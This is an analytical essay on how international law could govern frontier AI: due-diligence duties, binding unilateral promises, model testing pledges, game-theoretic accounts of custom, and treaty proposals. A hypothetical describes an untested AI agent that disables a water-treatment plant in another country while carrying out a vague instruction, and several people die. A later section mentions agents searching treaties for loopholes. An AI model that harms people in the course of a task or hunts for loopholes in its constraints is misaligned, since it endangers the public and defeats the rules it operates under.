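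The test's weakness is that its answer depends on how one describes the activity, and Pomson accepts that this takes judgement. *Trail Smelter* seems remote from AI if described as a case about fumes drifting across a border, but close if described as one about a dangerous business that a government could have controlled.

The climate opinion appears to count against Pomson. The International Court of Justice considered how the duty to prevent harm is "to be interpreted and applied" to climate change, and it relied mostly on its own earlier decisions instead of surveying what states had done about emissions. But Pomson argues that when the Court spoke of interpreting custom in the past, it may have meant only identifying the rule. Most participating states and organisations also agreed that the duty covered climate change, which is some evidence of acceptance as law. The duty already protected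 the environment, which includes the climate. The opinion shows that a general duty can reach a new kind of environmental harm, but extending it to non-environmental harm, such as an AI model disabling a hospital's computers, would be a bigger step.

### An untested model harms people abroad

Suppose a company in state A wants to release a frontier AI agent. State A's regulator knows that nobody has tested whether it can break into computer systems. The regulator has the staff and legal power to order a test but allows the release. A month later, while carrying out a customer's vague instruction, the agent disables the controls of a water-treatment plant in state B, and several people die.

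A lawyer who thinks the general duties already cover AI would probably conclude that state A broke them. The harm was significant, and the regulator could have acted. The regulator did not know about this danger, but it had good reason to suspect one and did not investigate. Ordering a test would have been a modest step compared with the possible harm. State A might still defend itself by showing that the best tests available at the time would not have revealed the problem.

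Pomson's approach would require a closer look at the precedents. The deaths are physical harm, and the agent ran on computers in state A, much as the fumes came from a smelter in Canada. But the fumes caused damage on their own, while the customer's instruction and the water plant's poor security also contributed to the deaths. *Corfu Channel* is closer, because Albania had to warn ships about mines regardless of who had laid them. However, states disagree about whether due diligence is already a binding duty in cyberspace. The case against state A would be weaker if someone had downloaded the model and run it in state B, since state A would then have allowed the export of a dangerous product rather than harmful operations on its territory.

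The argument that the no-harm duty applies would be weaker still if the agent had only deleted bank records. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to activities with physical effects across borders. Coco and Dias argue that the duty also covers some non-physical harm, and cite past practice on anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Those harms follow from physical dangers, so they are weak evidence that the duty covers lost data.

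Existing law most clearly requires a state to make a reasonable effort to prevent physical harm abroad. To meet this duty, the state needs laws that let it intervene and officials who use them.

A duty to assess the risk follows almost as clearly. In the 2015 case about the border road, the International Court of Justice said that the principle behind environmental assessments applies "generally to proposed activities" that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Those words could cover the release of an AI model, although someone who follows Pomson strictly would point out that the precedents all concern the environment. Coco and Dias think a state breaches the two main duties only once harm occurs, but the road case shows that failing to assess can be unlawful before there is any harm, so state A might have broken the law on the day of the release.

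The duty to notify other states is narrower. According to the 2015 judgment, a state must notify and consult the states that may be harmed once an assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal ordered Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. These rules suit neighbours who share a river or a sea. People could use a frontier model almost anywhere, so a state would struggle to decide whom to consult. It could more easily warn another state about a specific weakness in water-treatment plants.

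Existing law does not prescribe a particular test. The International Court of Justice has held that custom does not "specify the scope and content" of an environmental assessment, and there is no reason to expect more detail for AI. State A could therefore rely on the developer's own tests if that was reasonable. Custom also does not set a threshold of computing power or capability above which a model needs testing. Even the emission limits in *Trail Smelter* depended on a treaty.

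It is less clear whether a state must license frontier models. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, and the European human rights cases mention licensing. But states have never turned the Commission's articles into a treaty, and the European cases rest on a convention that binds only its members. A state could argue that strict supervision after release, with the power to withdraw a model, meets its duty of diligence as well as licensing would.

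### What a national legal position could add

A national legal position could help most in settling whether the duty covers AI at all. Under Pomson's approach, a state's acceptance of a rule covers what the state intended to accept. Older statements are sometimes broad enough to cover new technology. In 1964, for example, Czechoslovakia rejected "any external pressure" on a state's free choice of its political system, which would seem to include an online disinformation campaign run by another government. Most old statements about pollution are not that broad. A government could make its intention clear now by stating that its duty to prevent cross-border harm includes harm from frontier models.

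Costa Rica similarly states in its position on cyberspace that the customary duty applies to physical harm beyond the natural environment and to non-physical harm, including harm done through digital technology. Its examples include online incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns that hurt individuals. This statement is far clearer evidence of acceptance than an analogy with nuclear anxiety, but it shows only what Costa Rica accepts.

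A position on AI could also make the duty more precise. A government might say that a credible report of dangerous capabilities counts as knowledge, or that a state with a frontier developer must have the legal power to delay a release. It could name an office that other governments can contact about dangerous models. It could defensibly read the duty to assess as requiring every state to take reasonable steps to have frontier models tested, but it would go beyond the cases if it claimed that the law already requires independent experts to do the testing.

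Positions could still give a particular test some legal force indirectly. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that standards for due diligence can come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published guidance on due diligence for responsible AI. The guidance is for companies and does not bind states, but governments could cite it, or a more demanding standard for frontier models, as a measure of reasonable care. If many did so, a state that ignored the standard would find it harder to show it had been diligent, even if no customary rule required that specific test.

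Governments can also use declarations to interpret their existing duties narrowly. A state could publish a position that due diligence applies to AI but that a developer's voluntary tests are always enough to meet that duty. This reading would not bind other states, but if they left it unchallenged, it could become part of the evidence of what the duty requires.

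## The view that a state's public promise can bind it at once

A government can accept a legal duty without waiting for a customary rule to form, by making a public promise that it intends to be legally binding. The duty exists from that moment, and other states need not do anything. The leading authority is a dispute about French nuclear tests, in which the judges found that France's statements amounted to a binding promise, although France had never described them as one.

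### The French nuclear tests

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mostly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained of radioactive fallout, and France replied that the amounts were negligible. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice. Australia's case is *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). France did not appear, saying that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory. France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests anyway.

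During 1974, however, French officials began to say that these tests were ending:

- On 8 June the President's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round would be the last.
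- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make the 1974 tests the last in the atmosphere.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France could now continue its programme underground and had taken steps to do so the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. A questioner pointed out that he had left out the embassy's qualification about the normal course of events, and he confirmed it.

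Australia's attorney-general told the Court in July that the June announcement was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking". In September he told the Australian Senate that France still reserved the right to test in the atmosphere.

On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that France had bound itself to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The majority reasoned that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends it to. Other states do not have to accept the declaration, offer anything in return or even reply, because such a requirement would make it no longer unilateral. The form does not matter, so a statement at a press conference can be as binding as a signed document. The judges read the French statements together, gave the President's the most weight, and concluded that the defence minister's answer in October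 had removed the earlier qualification. In their view, France had addressed the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on its words.

France had always denied that its tests broke any rule of international law. The majority thought this made no difference, because a promise can create a new duty. Since Australia had now obtained what it wanted, the judges saw nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was unlawful. They added that Australia could return to the Court if France broke its word.

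### Did France really make a promise?

Six judges disagreed with the outcome. De Castro (1974), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, accepted that the French authorities were serious about stopping atmospheric tests, but distinguished announcing a policy from making a legal promise. He saw no sign that France had meant to give up the tests for good, even if its national defence required them again. He thought France regarded its statements as part of the "political domain". Four other dissenters pointed out that Australia and New Zealand had asked for a ruling on the law, and that the French statements gave them less security than a judgment would.

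De Castro's reading of the statements is the more natural one. None of them used the language of legal obligation, and the majority itself said that courts should interpret a statement narrowly when it limits a state's freedom. The majority also had a practical reason to read them as a promise. The American lawyer Thomas Franck observed in *Word Made Law* (1975) that the decision let the Court avoid a confrontation with France, which might well have ignored a ruling against it.

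Franck nevertheless welcomed the new rule. He thought courts should ask whether other states with a stake in the matter could reasonably take a statement as a commitment, not what the speaker privately intended. On this test, he argued, President Nixon had bound the United States, whatever Congress decided later, by telling South Vietnam's president that it would "react vigorously" to a new North Vietnamese offensive. If courts applied Franck's test to AI, many ministers' assurances about safety might be legal obligations, but later decisions have been much more cautious.

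The French promise was also narrow. In May 1995 France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in nuclear testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. That phrase did not rule out any particular explosion. Later that year France resumed testing in the South Pacific, this time underground. New Zealand tried to reopen the 1974 case and failed, because that judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Vera Esquivel (2012) recounts in *Judicial Support for Emerging Principles of International Environmental Law* that three judges thought the Court should have reopened it.

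### The rules on unilateral promises

The International Law Commission's guiding principles of 2006 draw on the 1974 judgments and other declarations. Any state can bind itself by a public promise, and its intention is decisive. To determine that intention, the Commission looks first at the text, then at the circumstances and other states' reactions. Those reactions are evidence of what the promise meant, although the promise does not need other states' acceptance to be binding.

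The speaker must have authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it because of their office. Other officials can bind the state within their own field if the state has authorised them. A technology minister might therefore be able to make a binding promise about AI testing, while the head of a government testing institute would probably need specific authorisation.

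A government cannot count on its domestic law to release it from a public promise. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a diplomatic note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later set aside under Colombian law because the minister had no authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia did not dispute the note's validity internationally. Similarly, a president's promise to stop the release of untested models might bind the state even if the legislature refused to pass the necessary law.

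A promise can be spoken or written, and a state can address it to one other state or to all of them. A public promise is good evidence that the state meant to commit itself. Egypt, for example, addressed its 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal to the entire international community. But a minister can also bind a state in a private meeting. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, assured Denmark orally that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish plans for Greenland, and in 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held Norway to this. Denmark had offered a similar assurance about Spitsbergen, so Norway's promise was closer to a bargain than the French statements were, as Franck notes.

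The promise's terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope favours the state that made it. The International Law Commission recommends particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee. This disadvantages a pledge on frontier AI, which a government would naturally address to everyone.

A state may withdraw a binding promise, but not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on whether the promise included terms for ending it, how far the states it was owed to have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. This partly answers Franck, who asked in 1975 whether a state could ever take back a promise that binds before anyone relies on it. Under the Commission's approach, a promise can bind without reliance, but reliance makes it harder to withdraw.

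The exception for changed circumstances is strict. It follows the corresponding rule for treaties, which generally requires a change that nobody foresaw and that radically transforms what the state still has to do. Governments already expect AI to become more capable, so one could not easily abandon a testing pledge by arguing that models had improved.

### Statements that did not bind

The International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986) showed how unusual the French case had been. In 1975, while African mediators were examining the disputed border, Mali's president told a journalist that his government would comply with their decision even if they ran the border through Mali's capital, Bamako. Burkina Faso argued that this statement bound Mali. The judges disagreed, although the speaker was a head of state and his words sounded at least as firm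 as those of the French ministers.

The judges distinguished the two cases by whether the government could have bound itself another way. France could hardly have made its commitment to the whole world except by declaration. Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement to accept the mediators' findings, but they had not. If a state made an AI pledge while treaty talks were under way, it could later use this argument to escape the pledge, saying it had been saving its legal commitments for the treaty.

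In 2006, the International Court of Justice found that a statement by Rwanda's justice minister was too vague to bind the state. She had told the UN Commission on Human Rights that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its remaining reservations to human rights treaties. Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention prevented the Court from hearing part of a case brought by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which argued that the minister's statement had removed it. The judges accepted that a justice minister might be able to bind a state on such matters. But the minister had not named the convention or given a date, and had been describing Rwanda's general human rights policy.

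### Promises made in court

States have recently used promises to persuade the Court that it does not need to act. Michael Ramsden, in *Not a Moot Point* (2026), examines five human rights cases in which this happened. All five concerned provisional measures, which are temporary orders the Court can make if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before its final decision.

In 2009 Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. Senegal's president had suggested that Senegal might lift Habré's house arrest if it could not find the money for a trial. A judge asked whether Senegal would promise to keep him in the country while the case was pending. Senegal made the promise, and the Court decided that it did not need to issue an order.

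Later promises were less successful. Myanmar described its efforts to bring Rohingya refugees home and punish past violence, but in 2020 the judges noted that it had presented no concrete measures to protect the Rohingya as a group. They also cited a General Assembly resolution on continuing abuses in Rakhine State. In 2024 they found that Israel's efforts to ease conditions in Gaza and its assurances about prosecuting incitement did not remove the risk to Palestinians there.

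Azerbaijan's promises were far more precise. After its military operation in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, its representative "formally" undertook to let ethnic Armenians leave or return safely, to protect their property and to admit UN inspectors. The Court held that these promises were legally binding but still issued an order, because the promises did not cover people who wanted to stay but might feel forced to leave. The order also covered matters Azerbaijan had already promised to address. One dissenting judge objected that the Court should not assume a state would break its word.

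In the fifth case, Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel. Germany described its strict export licensing and the sharp fall in its arms exports, and in 2024 the Court declined to issue an order. One judge thought this description worked much like a unilateral promise.

Ramsden sees in these cases a "gradual, though incomplete" move away from the approach of 1974, towards closer supervision of states that make promises, but the evidence is limited. Ramsden acknowledges that the promises by Myanmar and Israel might have failed only because they were too general, and Azerbaijan's because it left a gap. The strongest sign of closer supervision is that the judges ordered Azerbaijan to do things it had already bound itself to do. But they were deciding whether people were still in danger, which is a different question from whether a promise is binding. The cases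 therefore show only that a binding promise is less likely to keep the Court from acting, not that it has become harder for a state to bind itself.

### Two versions of an AI testing pledge

Suppose a foreign minister wants to announce at the UN General Assembly that frontier models must be tested before deployment. This version would almost certainly bind the state (the words that matter most are in bold):

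> "On behalf of my state, I declare to **all other states** that we **undertake, as an obligation under international law**, that **from 1 January 2028** we **will not permit** any developer in our territory to release **an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations** until **a body independent of the developer** has tested whether it can help make biological weapons or break into computer systems. We may end this undertaking **only by giving one year's public notice**."

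This version almost certainly would not:

> "My government **intends**, **in the normal course of events**, to **work with** developers so that **advanced** AI models undergo **appropriate** testing before deployment. We **hope** to announce the first arrangements **shortly**."

The speaker, the place and the audience are the same, so the difference comes from the wording. "Undertake, as an obligation under international law" makes explicit the intention to be bound, which the judges had to infer in the French case. "Intends" and "hope" describe a policy. "Will not permit" commits the government to a result that other states can check, whereas it could "work with" developers for years without stopping any release. The fixed date avoids the vagueness of Rwanda's "shortly". The figure for computing operations only roughly identifies frontier models, but it is much more definite than "advanced".

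The notice period limits the commitment but makes the promise look more like a legal one, since a government rarely needs formal terms for ending a mere policy. It would also prevent a new government from dropping the pledge immediately.

Even the binding version would have gaps if a court read it narrowly. A developer could use an untested model inside the company, because that is not a release. It could release a model that had failed the tests, because the pledge requires only that someone carry them out. It could also train a dangerous model with slightly less computing power than the pledge covers. These gaps resemble France's freedom to test nuclear weapons underground, and a careful drafter would close them before the minister spoke.

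The weaker version could become riskier for the government if ministers kept adding to it. The International Law Commission accepts that a series of statements can together bind a state even if none would alone. If the prime minister later told reporters that no untested model would ever be released, and the technology minister confirmed there were no exceptions, another state could cite the French case. That state would probably lose, given the decisions since then, but the government could avoid the argument by adding "this statement creates no legal obligations".

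### The limits of a promise

A promise binds only the state that makes it. If a country with no frontier developers adopted the binding version, it would accept a duty it might never have to perform. A country with several leading developers would restrain its own companies while their foreign competitors remained free. It could reduce this disadvantage by making its promise conditional on the same promise from other states that host such developers, but then a single refusal would leave it with no duty.

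Governments can also easily avoid being bound, because their lawyers know the French case and can write "intend" instead of "undertake". The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, for instance, resolved to cooperate without accepting a legal obligation. Franck hoped that the 1974 decision would make leaders less willing to break their promises, but it also gave them a reason to be more cautious about making any.

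A binding promise can also help a state avoid a ruling on its past conduct. Suppose state B sued state A over the untested agent that disabled its water-treatment plant, and state A then promised to test every model in future. If the judges followed the 1974 approach and decided that this promise was all state B really wanted, they would close the case without deciding whether state A had broken the law. State B could reduce this risk by also claiming compensation, which Australia had not done.

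Ramsden suggests that the International Court of Justice borrow safeguards from the European Court of Human Rights, which closed 397 cases in 2024 after governments made unilateral declarations. That court expects the government to admit a violation and offer adequate redress, and it considers whether the case raises a legal question that still needs an answer. The last safeguard would be especially useful for AI, because no international court has yet decided what states must do about dangerous models. The proposal would not help if one state could not bring another before a court.

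### Could parallel promises become custom?

If six governments made the binding version of the pledge, each would immediately owe a duty to every other state. Among the six, the result would resemble a treaty, except that each could choose its own wording and withdrawal terms. Differences in wording could leave them with very few shared obligations, particularly if courts read each promise narrowly.

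Promises can lack legal force even when all the states that have a technology make them. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, made statements about the security of states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the statements' content justified this doubt.

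Binding promises would not create customary law by themselves either. As with the anti-satellite pledge, a promise to do something is not a claim that the law already requires it. It may even suggest that the law does not, since a state has less need to promise what it already has to do. France, for example, made its commitment while insisting that it had been free to continue.

A government could avoid giving that impression by linking its promise to an existing duty. It could begin the pledge with "recognising that every state must take reasonable steps to prevent AI models from causing serious harm abroad", and present testing as its own way of meeting that duty. The opening words would be evidence of opinio juris for the general duty, while the testing requirement would bind only the state that promised it.

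The testing requirement could become customary law if states began to apply it to governments that had promised nothing. Unlike the Truman Proclamation, a testing pledge would give the states that copied it no new resource, so the number of pledges would be weaker evidence of custom than how states responded when one outside the group released an untested model. If the six only expressed regret, they would be treating testing as their own choice. But if they protested that the release was unlawful, and the other state replied that its tests had been adequate, both sides would be treating the duty as one that already applied to everyone.

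## The view that declarations are too weak and a treaty is needed

A government that protests against the release of an untested model shows that it thinks the law requires testing, but that law might not change what other governments do. Some critics think customary law never changes behaviour, because states follow it only when they would have acted the same way anyway. Others accept that custom can restrain states, but think frontier AI needs exact limits, inspectors and a permanent organisation, which only a negotiated treaty can provide. Both groups conclude that declarations are too weak, but the first group's reasons for doubting custom are also reasons to doubt a treaty.

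### Custom as a name for self-interest

Goldsmith and Posner (1999), in *A Theory of Customary International Law*, deny that states comply with custom out of a sense of legal obligation. In their view, both the rules and the compliance come from states pursuing their own interests. They sort the behaviour that lawyers call custom into four situations, which are easy to imagine for AI:

- **Coincidence of interest.** Each state does what suits it, whatever the others do. Governments might all test frontier models because an accident would hurt their own citizens first.
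- **Coercion.** A strong state makes weaker ones comply, for instance by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that allow untested releases.
- **Cooperation between two states.** Each holds back because it expects the other to retaliate.
- **Coordination between two states.** Each wants to do whatever the other does, as with a shared format for test reports.

Fifty governments might each test models for one of these reasons, and an observer could mistake this for a customary duty. If testing later caused one of them to start losing its lead in AI, it would stop testing despite the supposed duty. Goldsmith and Posner looked at the law on neutrality, diplomatic immunity and maritime jurisdiction and found no case that needed another explanation. They accept that many states could in theory cooperate against their immediate interests, but consider the necessary assumptions "quite strong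 and usually unrealistic".

The history of earlier declarations fits this critique fairly well. Coastal states readily accepted Truman's claim to the continental shelf, since the same principle gave each of them seabed. But three of the four states that have destroyed satellites with missiles have not accepted the pledge against such tests, which would require them to give something up.

Goldsmith and Posner extended the critique to official statements in their 2005 book *The Limits of International Law*. A state gives up almost nothing by promising to cooperate, so reliable and unreliable states will both promise. Other states learn nothing from the promise, but they would think badly of a state that refused to make it, so every state makes it. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. If the argument is right, a hundred national positions in favour of testing would be no evidence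 that any of those governments meant to require it.

### Reputation and close decisions

In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of the book, Guzman (2006) accepts that states are selfish and rational but denies that this makes custom irrelevant. A state that keeps its legal obligations becomes a more attractive partner, and other states have more reason to keep their obligations towards it. A breach damages the state's reputation for keeping its obligations. The damage may be small, but it can decide whether a government complies when its other reasons are evenly balanced. Custom would have no influence only if governments never faced such close decisions.

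Guzman admits that nobody has strong data on how much custom affects behaviour. The historical evidence is also disputed. One of the book's case studies concerned "free ships, free goods", the rule that protected an enemy's cargo on neutral ships in wartime. The legal scholar David Golove re-examined the historical record and concluded that custom played a "surprisingly robust role" in disputes between the United States and Britain over neutral trade.

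The argument about easily made promises also leaves unexplained why states make them. If custom never affects behaviour, a state gains nothing by appearing to respect it. Yet governments put real effort into legal argument. Guzman points out that the United States tried hard but failed to get Security Council support for invading Iraq in 2003. It has also argued for decades that custom requires "prompt, adequate, and effective" compensation when a government takes over foreign investments.

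Governments also differ in what they promise about AI. In September 2026, for example, Argentina's president told the UN General Assembly that his country was committed to not regulating AI pre-emptively. Official statements therefore help identify the opponents of a testing rule, but they are much less useful for telling which supporters would keep testing once it became burdensome. A supporter could show that it was serious by accepting a burden, such as a statute that delays its own companies' releases or a binding promise with a long notice period for withdrawal.

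Concern for reputation probably restrains states least where a rule on frontier AI would matter most. If a government expects a model to give it a decisive military or economic lead, its decision is not close enough for reputation to change. It may also hope to keep its good reputation in other fields, since states can have one reputation for trade and another for the environment. Guzman replies that a state will still protect any reputation it finds valuable. That could include a reputation for safe AI, if the state wants to sell models abroad.

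Supporters of an AI treaty should be careful about relying on Goldsmith and Posner, who are also sceptical that treaties can solve problems requiring many states to cooperate. The duty to keep treaties is a customary rule, and it binds even states outside the convention that codified it, including the United States. Guzman therefore asks why states bother to conclude treaties if custom adds nothing, when they could mark their most serious agreements in a simpler way, such as printing them on red paper. They probably do so because a legal obligation makes a promise more credible. If so, custom has some influence, and a treaty's advantage over a declaration must come from something else, such as making breaches easier to detect.

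### Custom as a repeated game

Norman and Trachtman model this dispute mathematically in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005). They argue that Goldsmith and Posner set up a false choice between law and self-interest, because a legal rule can change what is in a state's interest.

Suppose two states each have a leading AI developer. Each state would prefer that both test their models than that neither does. But each would do best if it skipped the tests while the other delayed its releases to run them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the states face the choice only once, both skip the tests. If they expect to face it repeatedly, each can make its testing depend on what the other has done. In the simplest strategy, known as grim trigger, a state runs the tests until the other skips them, then stops for good.

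Whether this threat works depends on a few quantities:

- *T* is what a state gains in each period when it breaks the rule alone.
- *R* is what it gets when both comply, which is less than *T*.
- *P* is what it gets when both break the rule, which is less than *R*.
- *d* is the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- *k* is the number of periods in which it can break the rule before the other state finds out and responds.

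Norman and Trachtman assume perfect information, so their model has no *k*. Adding it allows for secrecy, which matters for AI because much of the relevant work happens inside companies. A state that always complies receives *R* in every period. A state that cheats receives *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on. Once both totals are multiplied by (1 − *d*), compliance is at least as good as cheating if

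*R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ

which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other state responds after one period, *d* must be at least 0.5. If it responds after four, *d* must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is roughly 0.5. In both cases, the state must care at least half as much about the first period of punishment as about the present. Secrecy delays the punishment, so a state must be more patient to be deterred.

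The last column of this table shows what happens if the other state can do little harm by retaliating, so that *P* is 2.5:

| Periods before the other state responds (*k*) | Lowest *d* that sustains the rule, *P* = 1 | Lowest *d* that sustains the rule, *P* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Norman and Trachtman think a strong state is unlikely to comply with a rule that only weak states can enforce, unless it is extremely patient. A country with several leading AI developers is in roughly the position of that strong state towards most of the world. One remedy Norman and Trachtman mention is an independent arbiter who could organise a response by many states at once.

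Beliefs about the future of AI also affect *d*, which combines a state's patience with the probability that the game will continue. Suppose a government values the next period at 0.95 times the current one, but sees a 20 per cent chance in each period that someone will gain a decisive lead and make the rule pointless. Its *d* is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. With *P* = 1, that is enough to sustain the rule if discovery takes two periods but not if it takes four. So a government that believes it is in a race may break a rule it would otherwise keep.

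#### More states and more agreements

Goldsmith and Posner doubt that cooperation can survive among many states. Norman and Trachtman show that this depends on how the payoffs change as more states join. In one of their examples, the participants divide a fixed benefit while the gain from cheating alone stays the same, so the lowest *d* that sustains the rule rises from 1/2 with two states to 5/6 with four. But if each new participant makes the rule more valuable to the others, as with a common technical standard, a large group can be more stable than a small one. Testing could have either effect, because every additional state that tests makes the others safer, but a lone cheat gains more when all its rivals are delaying their releases.

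Other agreements can help support a difficult one. If each of the four states also has an agreement with one of the others, and a breach of either rule ends both, the lowest *d* falls from 5/6 to 7/10. With two such agreements it falls to 9/14, or about 0.64. A testing rule would therefore be more stable among states that also trade and share intelligence with one another, provided they were willing to risk those relationships over an untested model.

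The model shows that custom could restrain many selfish states, but not that it does. Nobody can measure the payoffs, and Norman and Trachtman claim only that such restraint is plausible. They offer the change in the law on state immunity as a possible example. States traditionally could not be sued in each other's courts. During the twentieth century most trading states came to allow lawsuits over a foreign state's commercial dealings, and the United States announced its change in the 1952 Tate Letter. Each state thereby accepted that people could sue it abroad. It had a reason to keep to the new rule, because a state that reclaimed full immunity would have had to grant it to others.

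The immunity case gives declarations some support, since the Tate Letter was one government's statement and the new rule imposed a burden. But immunity claims are made in open court, so other states can easily discover a breach and respond in kind. A breach of a testing rule might stay secret, and responding in kind would mean releasing untested models, which would endanger the retaliating state's own citizens. Guzman accepts that reciprocity works badly when a state cannot be excluded from the benefits of others' cooperation. States would need some other penalty, such as restrictions on chips or market access.

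### What a treaty could add

The model also supports a better argument for a treaty than the claim that custom is powerless. With *P* = 1, inspections that cut the time to discovery from four periods to two would lower the necessary *d* from 0.84 to 0.71. Agreed penalties would reduce what a state has left after a breach. A precise text would also help, because a state that has accepted a specific limit cannot easily deny breaking it. Even Goldsmith and Posner recognise this last benefit.

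Custom cannot supply most of these things. It sets no computing threshold for testing. Even if governments settled on one in practice, it would soon need revising as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power, and custom has no procedure for revising it. Some states would have to start ignoring the old threshold, and the others would have to decide whether those states were breaking the rule or proposing a new one.

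Inspection requires even more detailed terms. A government would have to let foreign officials into its companies' data centres, and it would want to know beforehand what they could examine and whom they could tell. It would also want the same access to its rivals' data centres. Someone would have to hire and pay the inspectors and decide what happens when they find a problem. States could promise some of this unilaterally, but few would open their most valuable laboratories without a reciprocal commitment.

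But a treaty need not include any of these features. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Breaches of an AI treaty without inspections might be as hard to detect as breaches of customary law.

#### A framework convention with protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas propose handling the technical detail in stages through a framework convention. States first agree on general duties and a way of making further decisions, then add specific obligations in later agreements called protocols. The alternative is a series of separate treaties that each deal with one problem, with no continuing process to connect them.

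The ozone treaties show how this can work. In 1985, states adopted a convention that mainly committed them to cooperate and do research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Guzman cites the dramatic fall in their use as evidence that treaties can solve collective problems. The protocol's members can also vote to tighten the limits without each having to ratify a new treaty. An AI protocol could use the same method to update a computing threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities.

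But states may never get beyond the first stage. Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they recommend a hybrid with a broad scope and some specific obligations from the start. Without those obligations, a government could join, take credit for supporting AI safety and then block every protocol, leaving the convention little better than a political declaration.

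The specific obligations in their hybrid would cover issues on which states already converge. Declarations would therefore be useful even to people who want a treaty, because they would show where states agree. If forty governments publish positions and all of them accept a duty to warn others about a dangerous model, but only ten accept independent testing, negotiators can put the duty to warn in the convention and leave testing for a protocol. The positions would have to be specific enough to compare, since states that all endorse "appropriate testing" could still disagree about what it requires.

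#### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes holding states to their agreements by having them design AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, if two states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids and an intelligence officer told an agent to disable the other state's grid, the agent would refuse.

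This would change the game described above, because the agent would prevent a breach that other states might otherwise discover only much later. It could also reduce the need to monitor everything a state does with its agents. Governments may reject such monitoring because it would expose their secrets. The proposal also addresses the danger that agents will search a treaty for loopholes, even without instructions from their government.

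States would still have to verify that the agents in use were the ones that followed the treaty. A government could show inspectors a compliant agent and secretly run another without the restriction. Checking an agent's design might be less intrusive than watching its operations, but it would not be easy. The agents would also have to interpret the treaty reliably. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that they could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or that states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. It notes that Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on the laws of war. The marketing suggests demand for such systems, but it is not evidence that the model obeys those laws under pressure.

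The proposal covers only part of the AI problem. It concentrates on agents that states deploy themselves and leaves private ones for later, so it would not have prevented the imagined accident at the water-treatment plant, where a private customer gave the instruction. It also does not require developers to test models before release. The article recommends treating the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them, without giving the agents legal personality, so that a state could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

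The article favours treaties partly because an agreed text gives AI agents something stable to follow. Custom has no such text, as Pomson points out in his argument about cyber operations. A binding unilateral promise does, so a state could build agents to follow its own public pledge. But other states would have less reason to trust a restriction that the state had written alone and could revise. Two rivals would probably both prefer a text that neither could change alone.

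### Türkiye's call for a convention

On 22 September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the UN General Assembly that a common international legal framework for AI was "long overdue". He urged states to move faster towards a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The prime minister of Barbados did not go as far, but said every state should be able to shape the rules on a technology that will affect them all. This is one of the better arguments for negotiations at the UN, because a small country with no AI developers and few government lawyers can easily miss a customary rule as it forms, while in treaty negotiations it would at least have a seat and a vote.

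Other speeches that week showed how hard such negotiations would be. Jahangir and Hendrix report that India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, and that Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Pakistan said it took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that a slowdown must not let a few countries or companies control access to the technology. Japan pointed to the existing principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which it had helped to launch. A convention that satisfied Pakistan would probably need to both restrict AI and promise access to it, which would give negotiators a second difficult subject.

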